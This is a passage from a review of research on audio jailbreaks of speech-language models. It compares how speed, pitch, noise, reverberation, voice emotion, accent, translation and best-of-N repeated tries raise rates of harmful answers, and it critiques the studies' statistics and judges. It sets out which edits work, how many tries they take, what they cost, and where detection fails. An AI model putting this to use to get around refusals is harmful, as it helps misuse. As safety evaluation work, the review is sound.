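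One possible explanation is the typed instruction to write a long answer. The audio edits did not change this instruction, and it may have led the January models to write at length in response to recordings they barely understood. A longer answer also gives the judge more text in which to find something unsafe. Without the instruction, a model may respond to fast speech with a short reply or a request to repeat the question.

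The 50-word rule could then lower the rate further. Suppose a model gives harmful answers of about 60 words to 40 of 100 unedited requests. If an edit shortens those answers to 45 words, the attack success rate falls from 40% to zero, although the model still complies with the same requests. The rule can only lower the rate for a given set of answers, so it cannot be the reason four of the five models had higher starting rates in the enlarged study, but it could be the reason a particular edit appeared to make SALMONN-13B safer. Checking this would require the lengths of the answers, or the same answers scored with and without the rule.

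The edited recordings may also have differed, since the software used for the January speed edit is unknown. Researchers could easily test this explanation and the others by playing the same 520 edited recordings to SALMONN-13B with and without the typed instruction, then scoring every answer with and without the length rule. The direction in which speed affects the SALMONN models is still unsettled.

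### Judges, human raters and starting rates

Llama Guard 3 labels an answer safe or unsafe, whereas the GPT-4o judge in *JALMBench* uses a five-point scale, so the two methods can disagree about the same answer. A specific harmful reply of 30 words could score 5 with GPT-4o and would count in the January study if Llama Guard 3 labelled it unsafe, but the enlarged study would exclude it for its length. A long reply that contains unsafe material but doesn't answer the question could count under Llama Guard 3 yet get a middling score from GPT-4o.

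Cheng and colleagues compared their scoring with the judgements of three volunteers. The volunteers read the answers that seven models, six of them open, gave to 262 unedited explicit requests. They found more harmful answers than the automated scoring did for every model. Out of 262 answers from each model, the counts for four of the open models were:

| Model | Llama Guard 3 with length rule | Three volunteers |
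|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 126 | 138, 135, 137 |
| SALMONN-7B | 83 | 94, 91, 89 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 35 | 41, 45, 39 |
| VITA-1.5 | 9 | 19, 17, 14 |

Each volunteer's count was within 12 answers, or 4.6 percentage points, of the automated count. Cheng and colleagues say that the volunteers also recognised the successes that Llama Guard 3 had found, so when the automated scoring was wrong, it had usually missed a harmful answer rather than flagged a harmless one. They attribute the extra successes that the volunteers counted to differences in the volunteers' criteria. The 50-word minimum may also have contributed, if the volunteers counted short harmful answers.

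The volunteers' counts were only 7% to 10% higher than the automated count for BLSP, but 56% to 111% higher for VITA-1.5, because its automated count was so low. The gap for VITA-1.5 was 5 to 10 answers, or 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points, about as large as most of the changes that edits produced in that model.

Comparing the rates before and after an edit is fair if the automated scoring misses the same share of harmful answers in both cases. That share may differ when an edit makes answers shorter or less coherent, and the volunteers did not assess any answers to edited recordings. Checking SALMONN's answers to noisy requests would have been especially useful, because they showed the largest increases.

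A model's rate before any edit also depends on the choice of requests and scoring. Qwen2-Audio's unedited rate is 6.4% in the January study. In the enlarged study, it is 16.8% on explicit requests and 6.8% on implicit ones. On the 262 explicit requests that the volunteers checked, it is 13.3%, but that sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference from 16.8%. SALMONN-13B's unedited rate is 14.8% in the January study, and 31.3% on explicit requests and 12.9% on implicit ones in the enlarged study.

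These gaps are similar in size to the effects of the edits. SALMONN-7B's unedited rate differs by 22.2 points between the January study and the explicit set, slightly more than the largest increase any edit caused in that model on the explicit requests. A rate from *JALMBench* would also come from different requests and a different judge. Comparing one paper's edited rate with another paper's unedited rate could therefore suggest an effect that no edit caused, or hide a real one.

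The ranking of the five models that both studies tested changed less than their rates of harmful answers. On unedited speech, BLSP had the highest rate in the January study and on both sets in the enlarged one, followed by the two SALMONN models, then Qwen2-Audio, then SpeechGPT. Only the SALMONN models swapped places, and they were 0.1 points apart on explicit requests.

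## Experiments that try many edits on each request

Someone who is refused a harmful answer can play the same request again at a higher pitch, faster, or over noise. Several studies imitate this by preparing many edited versions of each request and counting the request as a success if any version gets a harmful answer. This method gives far higher success rates than single edits do. For example, 19 of 20 single edits reduced the number of harmful answers Qwen2-Audio gave to explicit requests, but when testers tried 32 combinations of edits on each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to almost half of the requests.

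### The any-of-N success rate

The any-of-N success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of N edited versions receives a harmful answer. Adding more versions can raise this rate but never lower it.

The rate can rise even if the edits do nothing. Suppose a model picks its words with some randomness and gives a harmful answer with probability p on every try, independently of the other tries. The chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

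any-of-N success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 2% chance of success per try (p) and 32 tries (N), the chance that every try fails is 0.98³², or about 52%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 48%.

Suppose instead that the edits make the model safer, halving that chance from 2% to 1%. The any-of-32 success rate is then about 28%. A tester who compared this with a single unedited try would correctly report a rise from 2% to 28%, even though every edit made a harmful answer less likely.

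An any-of-N success rate is also a poor guide to how often the edited recordings succeeded on average, which a reader needs to know to judge whether the edits helped on average. If 48% of requests succeed at least once in 32 tries, the average could be anywhere from 1.5%, if each of those requests succeeded exactly once, to 48%, if all 32 versions of those requests succeeded.

### Thirty-two combinations on 262 requests

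Cheng and colleagues tested repeated tries with 262 of their explicit requests. They made 32 versions of each, 8,384 recordings in all, and every version combined several edits from their toolbox. The table gives the results for six open models in per cent. The last column gives the prediction of the formula above if every edited version were as likely to succeed as the unedited recording.

| Model | One unedited try | Any of 32 versions | Prediction for 32 independent tries |
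|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 48.1 | 87.8 | over 99 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.6 | 85.1 | over 99 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 16.8 | 65.7 | over 99 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3 | 48.8 | 99 |
| SpeechGPT | 12.2 | 42.4 | 98 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.4 | 47.7 | 67 |

VITA-1.5 changed the most. It gave harmful answers to 9 of the 262 requests when they were unedited, and to about 125 of them in at least one version. On a single try it looked much safer than Qwen2-Audio, but over 32 tries the two were almost equally vulnerable.

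In this comparison, each request got one try unedited and 32 tries edited, and each edited recording combined several edits. Cheng and colleagues show the outcome of every try in a coloured grid but give no average success rate for the edited versions, so their results do not separate the effect of combining edits from the effect of trying repeatedly.

The rates may also depend on how the researchers chose the combinations. An appendix describes them as "optimized via grid search", which could just mean that the researchers worked through a grid of settings. But if they kept the combinations that did best on these 262 requests, the same combinations would have lower rates on new requests.

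### Why the rates fall short of the prediction

All six models gave harmful answers to fewer requests than the formula predicts, with a gap of 50 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio. Either the edited versions succeeded less often than the unedited recordings, or some requests succeeded repeatedly while others never did.

Lower success per try probably explains only part of the gap. In the larger single-edit test, Qwen2-Audio's success rate was still 9.1% under the edit that lowered it most. At that rate, 32 independent tries would succeed at least once on about 95% of requests. For independent tries to give only 48.8%, the average success rate per try would have to fall to about 2.1%. A fall that large is possible, since stacked edits could garble speech more than single edits do, but SALMONN-7B would need a similar fall, from 31.6% to 5.8%.

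More likely, successes cluster on certain requests. Suppose Qwen2-Audio always refuses half of the requests and gives a harmful answer to each of the others 26.6% of the time. With one try per request, 13.3% of all requests would get a harmful answer. With 32 tries, nearly every request in the second half would get at least one, so the any-of-32 success rate would be about 50%.

This imaginary model comes very close to the real result, even though the sound has no effect on its chances of success. Playing the same unedited recordings 32 times would have produced the same 50%. The clustering makes the 48.8% less alarming in one way, since about half of the requests failed on every attempt, but it also makes it unclear how much the edits contributed.

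### Repeating the unedited recording

To measure that contribution, a tester can play each unedited recording N times with the same sampling settings and compute the any-of-N success rate. The edits add the difference between the rate for N edited versions and this rate. Comparing N edited tries with one unedited try would also count any gain from repetition alone as an effect of the edits.

Cheng and colleagues did not run this control. They used each model's official default settings, which for some models may include random word choice, so the rise from 13.3% to 48.8% could come partly from repeated sampling.

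In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced the general method of trying random edits until one works, and applied it to text, images and sound. As a control, they repeated the unedited requests the same number of times. The edited requests succeeded more often, so the edits helped beyond just providing more attempts.

Later studies by Peng and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues instead removed the randomness by using greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. The same recording should then produce the same answer every time, so repeating an unedited recording should not raise its success rate. If an edited version gets a harmful answer and the original does not, the edit caused the difference.

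Even with greedy decoding, these experiments don't show that pitch or noise has a specific effect on refusals. Some requests probably leave a model so close to the boundary between refusing and answering that almost any change in the input could change the outcome. Trying 20 edits then gives 20 chances to get an answer, even though each edit produces the same result every time it is repeated. A suitable control would be 20 changes that a listener would barely notice, such as a slightly different volume or a short silence at the end. If those worked as well as pitch shifts and noise, the models would have a general problem with small changes in their input.

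*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of Best-of-N jailbreaking, extends the method by collecting M answers for each of N edited versions of a request, instead of one answer per version. This can distinguish a version that almost always works from one that worked once by luck.

### Eighteen edits and 600 edits

Peng and colleagues tried two sets of edits on their 246 requests. One consisted of the 18 settings that Xiao and colleagues had used, each applied alone. The other followed *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and used up to 600 versions of each request, each with random changes to its speed, pitch, volume and background sounds. Averaged over all twelve models, including two commercial ones, the success rate was 21.5% for unedited speech, 54.2% for any of the 18 edits and 88.9% for any of the 600. (A summary table in the same paper lists 45.4% and 54.2% for these two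 tests, apparently because its column headings are out of order. The results for individual models average to 54.2% and 88.9%.)

The results for the ten open models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unedited | Any of 18 single edits | Any of up to 600 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.6 | 92.3 | 98.8 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
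| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 69.5 | 81.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 19.5 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 58.1 | 90.2 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 32.1 | 89.8 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 11.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The paper also gives GLM-4-Voice's unedited rate as 26.4% in some places, but only 19.5% fits the overall average of 21.5%.

The 18-edit test is easier to interpret than the test with 32 combinations because each recording had only one edit and the models decoded greedily. Its results also give a minimum for how many requests switched to harmful answers, whereas the single-edit studies did not report how many switched in either direction. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to about 18 of the 246 unedited requests. It gave a harmful answer to at least one edited version of about 84 requests, so at least 66 switched to a harmful answer after an edit.

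This result is consistent with the earlier finding that most single edits slightly lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate. An edit could turn ten harmful answers into refusals and eight refusals into harmful answers. The number of harmful answers would fall by two, but the attacker would gain answers to eight requests that the model had refused. If the next edit works on eight different requests, the any-of-N success rate rises while the average stays low. DiVA's count, by contrast, rose only from 19 requests to 29, so few of its refusals depended on the sound of the recording, at least under these 18 edits.

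With up to 600 versions of each request, the models became hard to tell apart. All ten had rates between 81.3% and 99.6%, compared with 11.8% to 97.6% under the 18 edits. DiVA's rate rose to 85.3%, while Spirit LM's barely changed. The two sets contain different edits, so the larger number of versions is not the only possible reason for the change. Still, the rate at a large N doesn't show how many tries an attack took, which matters in practice because a model that complies after 300 tries is harder to misuse than one that complies after three. Peng and colleagues found that a successful attack with these versions took 57.7 tries on average.

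A long search also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses every version of a request, but the judge wrongly labels one refusal in 1,000 as harmful. If those errors were independent, about 45% of such requests would count as successes after 600 tries. Real errors probably aren't independent, because a judge tends to label similar refusals the same way, so the true inflation should be smaller. Human checkers disagreed with the judge in this way on only three of 180 sampled answers. However, that sample covered all the attacks in the benchmark, so it is little help in estimating how often the judge was wrong about the one answer in hundreds that ended a search.

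*Audio Jailbreak*, which introduced the benchmark AJailBench, uses earlier answers to choose later edits instead of drawing them at random. It found that even small edits that preserve the meaning can considerably weaken the refusals of leading models. Its recordings were spoken versions of text jailbreaks, so the requests were already worded to get past refusals before any edits were made. The number of tries is also harder to compare with N in the other studies, because each try depends on the results of earlier ones.

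### How success grows with the number of tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* is best known for its finding about scale. Its success rates averaged 70% across models and types of input, and they kept rising over several orders of magnitude of N. The researchers fitted the rise with a power law:

−log(any-of-N success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. If b is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in N halves the left-hand side, so the new success rate is the square root of the old one. A success rate of 25% after 100 tries would become 50% after 1,000 and about 71% after 10,000.

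In the text experiments of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the first 100 of 10,000 tries accounted for 53% to 71% of the successes on Claude and GPT models and 22% to 30% on Gemini models.

Differences between requests can explain why the curve flattens. If every request had the same chance p of success on each try, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded would be (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Suppose instead that the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average of (1 − p)^N over all requests is then exactly

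1 / (N + 1)

Half of the requests have yet to succeed after one try, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99. For a large number of tries N, this fraction follows a power law. The easy requests succeed right away, and those left increasingly have a tiny chance of success on each try, so each further success takes more tries.

A real test set is finite, so it has a hardest request. If that request succeeds on 1% of tries, then after several hundred tries only it and a few others like it have yet to succeed, and the share of requests in that group shrinks exponentially again. *Escaping Alignment* reports this pattern in open-weight models of intermediate size, with limits of around 10,000 tries. It finds that success does not follow one fixed power law, and that the later switch to exponential decline is consistent with a limited set of requests, the hardest of which determine when the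 switch occurs. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested text models, offers another explanation. In its theory, the success rate approaches 100% as a power of the number of samples under a weak attack, and exponentially under a strong one.

Given this disagreement, testers of audio edits should be careful about extending a curve beyond the number of tries they have made. A power law fitted to the first 20 versions could overestimate or underestimate the rate at 600, depending on how many very resistant requests the set contains. The curves can also take these shapes without the edits having any particular effect, since repeated sampling of unedited requests can produce the same shapes.

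### Signal edits and voice variations on ten newer models

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published a comparison that used newer models and checked whether the edited words stayed intelligible. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, converted them to speech with one synthetic voice, and tested them on ten open models. Each model received every request unedited, then in two sets of 20 versions.

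The first set applied signal edits to the English recording. Each version had a random combination of changes to features such as speed, pitch, loudness, noise, echo and file compression. The changes were milder than those of Cheng and colleagues, with pitch shifts of at most about three semitones and speeds between 0.8 and 1.25 times normal. In a sample of 160 edited recordings, a speech recogniser got 1.9% of the words wrong on average. The researchers also replaced any base recording whose edited versions had a word error rate above 25% in the main test.

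The second set kept the meaning of each request but varied the synthetic speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking rate and language. In both sets, the first of the 20 versions was the default recording, so the success rate for at least one of the 20 versions includes requests that succeeded with the default.

With 100 requests, each percentage in the table is also a number of requests.

| Model | Unedited (%) | Any of 20 signal edits (%) | Any of 20 voice variations (%) |
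|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 62 | 55 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 19 | 40 | 66 |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 13 | 37 | 60 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7 | 34 | 59 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 6 | 24 | 53 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2 | 13 | 53 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0 | 3 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Average | 7.1 | 22.3 | 45.8 |

Signal edits roughly tripled the average rate, from 7.1% to 22.3%. Because the models used greedy decoding, the 15.2-point increase should reflect changes in the sound rather than chance variation between repeated attempts. The effect depended heavily on the model, and models that reliably refused the unedited requests mostly kept refusing across 20 mild edits. The five models with the highest unedited rates also had the five highest rates with signal edits. The four that gave at most one harmful answer without edits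 gave at most six with them (Qwen3-Omni gave one).

DeSTA2.5 receives a transcript along with the sound, which might explain why signal edits had so little effect on it. But Qwen3-Omni, an end-to-end model that receives no separate transcript, was at least as stable. MOSS-Audio-4B's low rates reflect a general tendency to refuse, since it also refused 56% of harmless requests.

Each request received the default signal settings and 19 random combinations from more than 55 million possible ones. The figures are therefore rates for 20 tries per request, and more tries would probably have found further successes in some models.

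### Translation in the voice variations

The voice variations reached a success rate of 45.8%, about twice that of the signal edits, and had a higher success rate against nine of the ten models. Feng and colleagues conclude that different "acoustic realizations" of the same request can substantially alter a model's behaviour. But most of the recordings were translations into nine other languages. Of the 2,000 recordings, 100 were the default English versions, and only 183 of the other 1,900 were in English, an average of fewer than two per request.

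Translation changes the words of a request as well as its sound, so it could affect even a cascaded system, because the transcript would be in another language. A model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples may refuse less reliably in Korean or Portuguese, whatever the speaker sounds like.

An appendix gives the share of successful recordings that used each language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate, but these shares don't show how much the voice contributed. As N grows, the successes spread over many values of every feature. That would happen even if only the language mattered, because the other features varied at random in the same recordings. The breakdown also pools all the models, with and without defences. Feng and colleagues call it descriptive and warn against reading it as the effect of any single feature.

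A success rate for the English variations alone would help separate the effect of voice from that of translation, preferably using a new set with 20 English versions of each request. Peng and colleagues varied voice and language separately, with one try at a time, and found that language changed the success rates much more than English accents did, usually lowering them. Even if each language has a lower average success rate, the chance that at least one of 20 versions succeeds can still be high if different languages work on different requests, as single edits appear to do for Qwen2-Audio. Until someone tests the two separately, the 45.8% is best read as a result for translation and voice together, and the 22.3% as the better estimate for audio edits.

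### What repeated tries cost

Feng and colleagues also timed each method. One unedited request took 3.3 seconds, including speech synthesis, the model's answer and the judge's verdict. The 20 signal edits took 58.5 seconds per request, including 33.5 seconds to prepare the recordings. The 20 voice variations took 74.8 seconds, including 43.5 seconds for speech synthesis. These times depend on the hardware and software. The editing step processed one recording at a time, so an attacker could shorten it by editing several at once.

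The most effective method of rewording requests in the same comparison averaged 37.6% with a single try and took 11.9 seconds, while the signal edits took about five times as long to reach 22.3%. An attacker who can reword a request would have little reason to start by changing its pitch.

Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Methods that exceeded 60%, including the one with up to 600 versions, usually took at least 100 seconds per request, while the 18 single edits needed about ten. The researchers call the slower methods impractical in the real world, which seems too strong. A two-minute delay would spoil a live conversation, but it would hardly deter someone who wants one particular answer and can leave a script running. At 74.8 seconds each, Feng and colleagues' 100 requests would take just over two hours. On a hosted service, the number of tries is probably a greater obstacle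 than the time, because the provider can notice when one account sends 20 versions of the same request within a minute. This check doesn't apply to someone running an open model on their own computer.

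## Experiments that vary the speaker's voice

People's voices differ in accent, mood, age and gender without any editing. In their May 2026 search, Feng and colleagues varied all of these and the language at once, so their results cannot show how much each one mattered. Other researchers changed the emotion or the accent and kept the words the same. Averaged over many models, emotion and ordinary English accents had little effect on the attack success rate. But the effect on individual models was often large, with some giving harmful answers more often and others less often.

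### Why a new voice changes several things at once

To test an accent or an emotion, researchers need a new recording of the request, from a person or a speech synthesiser. This recording is closer to what a user might say than one shifted by eight semitones, but its effect on a model is harder to interpret. An angry speaker may talk louder, faster and at a higher pitch, and may pronounce vowels differently. Any of these differences could explain a change in the model's answers, as with the celebrity voices in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*.

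Many synthesisers also speak the same sentence slightly differently each time, so two neutral versions of a request in the same voice could get different answers. Testing several neutral versions of each request would show how large this effect is.

### Making and checking emotional speech

The most detailed test of emotion comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They synthesised each of the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotional voices (angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad), each at low, medium and high intensity. This produced 16 versions of each request, or 8,320 recordings in all.

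The synthesiser, CosyVoice 2, imitates the manner of a reference recording. The references came from CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech labelled by emotion and intensity. Human annotators checked that each new recording sounded natural and matched the written request, and labelled its emotion and intensity. To qualify, annotators had to label CREMA-D samples with at least 95% accuracy. The researchers synthesised a recording again unless at least three annotators agreed unanimously on its labels.

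This is a much stricter check than Xiao and colleagues or Cheng and colleagues made of their edited recordings. Its one weakness is that the annotators already knew the text. Feng and colleagues do not report a word error rate, so a model may have misheard words that the annotators found clear.

The researchers kept the speaker's identity fixed, but the recordings differed in length as well as emotion. Disgusted recordings averaged 8.35 seconds and fearful ones 6.98 seconds, although the words were the same. The paper also doesn't report how many reference recordings were used for each emotion and intensity. If the researchers used one clip of strong disgust for all 520 requests, a result for strong disgust could reflect some peculiarity of that clip.

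### Harmful answers by emotion

The researchers tested eight open models and two of Google's Gemini models. Each model received the recording with a typed instruction to respond to the speech, and used greedy decoding. GPT-4o judged whether each answer both followed the request and gave harmful information. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent, with the plain average of the ten models in the last row.

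| Model | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 72.9 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| SALMONN-7B | 34.2 | 22.3 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 17.5 | 12.8 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
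| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 19.9 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 20.0 |

The emotion that most often drew harmful answers varied by model. It was anger for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Typhoon-audio, disgust for SALMONN-13B, and sadness for Qwen2-Audio. SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT gave harmful answers less often to every emotion than to neutral speech.

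The size of these changes also varied between models. With 520 neutral recordings and 1,560 for each emotion, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 percentage points at SALMONN-13B's rates of harmful answers and about 2.5 points at MiniCPM-o-2.6's. By this rough margin, at least one emotion clearly differed from neutral speech in the two SALMONN models, Typhoon-audio, SpeechGPT and MiniCPM-o-2.6, but none did in the other five models. Feng and colleagues count Qwen2-Audio among the unstable models because the gap between its highest and lowest rates is about as large as its average rate, but that average is only 1.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni gave between two and six harmful answers out of 1,560 for each of the five emotions.

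The researchers also measured the share of answers that contained no standard refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". When the speech changed from neutral to angry, this share rose from 82.7% to 91.3% for SALMONN-7B, while the attack success rate, the share of harmful answers, fell from 34.2% to 22.3%. The two measures therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether anger made the model safer. Harmful answers presumably became less common because more answers missed the point of the request.

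Checking for refusal phrases can also miss harmful answers. For SALMONN-13B with disgusted speech, GPT-4o judged 81.0% of the answers harmful, but only 75.8% lacked a refusal phrase. At least one answer in 20 therefore contained a refusal phrase but was still harmful, in GPT-4o's judgement.

### Harmful answers by intensity

Feng and colleagues expected stronger emotion to have a stronger effect. For each model, they took the emotion (other than neutral) with the highest attack success rate and compared its three intensities, again in per cent:

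| Model and emotion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B, disgusted | 88.1 | 72.3 | 82.7 |
| Typhoon-audio, angry | 71.0 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| SALMONN-7B, happy | 34.6 | 29.0 | 32.9 |
| SpeechGPT, sad | 15.6 | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, angry | 3.5 | 3.7 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgusted | 3.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, disgusted | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, sad | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
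| DeSTA2.5, fearful | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sad | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

They conclude that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk, and suggest that models may be more vulnerable to subtle, natural variation than to exaggerated emotion. Medium intensity had the highest rate in five of the ten models, but it led the second-highest by only 1 to 17 of the 520 requests, and each of these gaps is small enough to be due to chance.

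The largest differences between intensities don't fit the claim. SALMONN-13B gave harmful answers to far fewer requests at medium intensity than at low or high intensity. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 19 requests spoken with medium anger and 88 with strong anger. Averaged over the ten models, the rate of harmful answers is lowest at medium intensity, at 21.2%, compared with 22.3% at low and 23.0% at high.

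The table supports the narrower finding that stronger emotion does not reliably lead to more harmful answers. Even this finding is based on only one emotion per model, chosen because its overall rate was high. Repeating the comparison for all five emotions would show whether MiniCPM-o-2.6 reacts to strong emotion in general or only to strong anger.

### Accented English and translated speech

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested accents, languages and added acoustic effects on five open models (Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MiniCPM-o-2.6, MERaLiON and Ultravox). They chose models that, according to a public ranking, refused most harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

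The researchers used two kinds of accent, both computer-generated. The accents they call natural came from voices trained on, for example, Kenyan or Australian English. The ones they call synthetic came from voices built for another language, such as Japanese, reading English text. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five models, before the researchers added any effects.

| Kind of speech | Attack success rate (%) |
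|---|---|
| American English | 2.0 |
| English voices with a regional accent | Nigeria 2.1, Philippines 2.2, Kenya 2.4, Australia 2.4, South Africa 2.7, Singapore 3.2 |
| Voices for other languages reading English | Chinese 2.8, Tamil 6.0, Korean 13.1, Spanish 14.1, Portuguese 15.7, Arabic 18.7, Japanese 19.3 |
| Requests translated and spoken in that language | French 4.8, Spanish 5.4, Portuguese 6.3, Italian 6.5, German 12.3 |

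Requests in the six regional accents get harmful answers about as often as requests in American English. Each accent had one voice and 400 requests, so a rate of 2% for one model means eight harmful answers.

The voices built for other languages had much higher rates, but these results may not apply to people who speak English as a second language. A Japanese synthesiser given English text may pronounce the words with Japanese sounds in a way that no fluent speaker would. Roh and colleagues suspect that artefacts of the synthesis made these recordings more effective. Their results are consistent with this, since Spanish voices had a rate of 14.1% when they read English but 5.4% for requests spoken in Spanish, so a Spanish voice is not enough to produce the higher rate. A word error rate would show how much of the English remained intelligible, but the researchers do not report one for these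 voices.

The rate was 2.4% for the English originals, 3.9% for typed German translations and 12.3% for spoken German. The change of language therefore accounts for only part of the increase, and the rest came from using speech instead of text.

Peng and colleagues found that other languages usually lowered the attack success rate. Their choice of models may explain why this disagrees with the result from Roh and colleagues. Some of the models Peng and colleagues tested complied often in English and probably understood other languages poorly, so their rates had room to fall. All five models that Roh and colleagues used contain parts of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on many languages, and their attack success rates started near 2%, so they could hardly fall further.

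### Reverberation and echo

The largest figures in the same paper come from acoustic effects, which edit the recording without changing the speaker. Reverberation imitates the many overlapping reflections of sound in a space such as a room. Echo adds one quieter copy of the speech about 0.2 seconds later.

Roh and colleagues highlight an increase of 57.25 percentage points in MERaLiON's rate of harmful answers, from 4.0% to 61.25%, after they added room reverberation to requests in the Kenyan-accented voice. Most of that increase does not depend on the accent, since the same reverberation raised MERaLiON's rate for American English from 4.9% to 44.0%. Across all five models, the reverberation raised the average rate to about 28% for American English and about 32% for the regional accents.

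The reverberation also made the words harder to recognise. The newest version of Whisper that the researchers used had a word error rate of 38% on reverberant American speech and 101% on the Kenyan-accented voice. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that the recogniser adds. MERaLiON's listening component is based on an earlier Whisper model, so it probably misrecognised most of those requests.

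Llama Guard 3 may therefore have counted unsafe answers that had little to do with the requests. The researchers say that their judge filters out unrelated answers, but they checked this by hand only on 50 answers per language to audio with echo, which left the words far clearer than reverberation did. So the 61.25% is weak evidence that reverberation makes models comply with requests they have understood.

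Some results for translated speech also look like copying errors. For Spanish, four of the five models each have the same rate, to two decimal places, under effects that imitate a railway station and whispering. Several other pairs of values repeat in the same way.

### British, Indian and human voices

Peng and colleagues also varied the voice in *JALMBench*, using models that complied more often to begin with. Averaged over their twelve models, the attack success rate was 21.5% with the default synthetic voice, 22.1% with a British accent, 24.5% with an Indian accent and 21.5% with recordings of human speakers. The match between the default voice and human recordings is reassuring about the average results of the many experiments that use only synthetic speech.

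The averages hide large changes in individual models. With the British accent, Spirit LM's rate of harmful answers rose from 27.2% to 39.8%, while SALMONN-13B's fell from 38.6% to 19.1%. Out of 246 requests, that is 31 more harmful answers from Spirit LM and 48 fewer from SALMONN-13B. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points at these rates, so both changes are probably real. They nearly cancel out in the average over twelve models.

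SALMONN-13B's lower rate does not necessarily mean that it refused more often, since angry speech made both harmful answers and refusals rarer in SALMONN-7B.

### Whether the results conflict

Feng and colleagues' results for emotion are more similar to Peng and colleagues' results for accent than their descriptions suggest. The averages hardly changed in either experiment, and those for emotion ranged only from 18.9% for fearful speech to 20.8% for disgusted speech. Both groups also found individual models that shifted by 10 points or more, in different directions. Feng and colleagues emphasised these models and described substantial safety inconsistencies between emotions, while Peng and colleagues emphasised the average.

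The regional accents in Roh and colleagues' experiment also barely changed the average. The higher rates in that experiment came from translation, reverberation and voices reading a language they were not built for. Peng and colleagues' British and Indian accents can be fairly compared only with Roh and colleagues' regional voices.

The rest of the set-up can matter more than the speaker's emotion. Xiao and colleagues used the same 520 requests as Feng and colleagues, but SALMONN-13B's rate was 14.8% in Xiao's experiment and 72.9% with a neutral voice in Feng's. The two experiments used different synthetic voices, typed instructions and judges. No emotion changed the model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points from neutral speech.

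Age and gender have received less attention than accent and emotion. In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied age, gender and emotion, partly by rewording the requests, and found that such changes can weaken the refusals of four open models. Voice may matter even when the request is typed. *Acoustic Interference* (2026) reports that audio with harmless words but certain vocal qualities can make models comply with typed harmful requests.

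### Unequal treatment of speakers

If refusals depend on the voice, someone acting in good faith may set off an unsafe answer by accident, as Feng and colleagues point out. A person who asks about a dangerous act while angry or frightened may need a refusal more than someone who asks calmly. MiniCPM-o-2.6 protected the angriest speakers least, giving harmful answers to 3.3% of requests in a neutral voice and 16.9% of those in a strongly angry one. However, the AdvBench requests are openly malicious, and the paper does not report separate results for questions a distressed person might ask.

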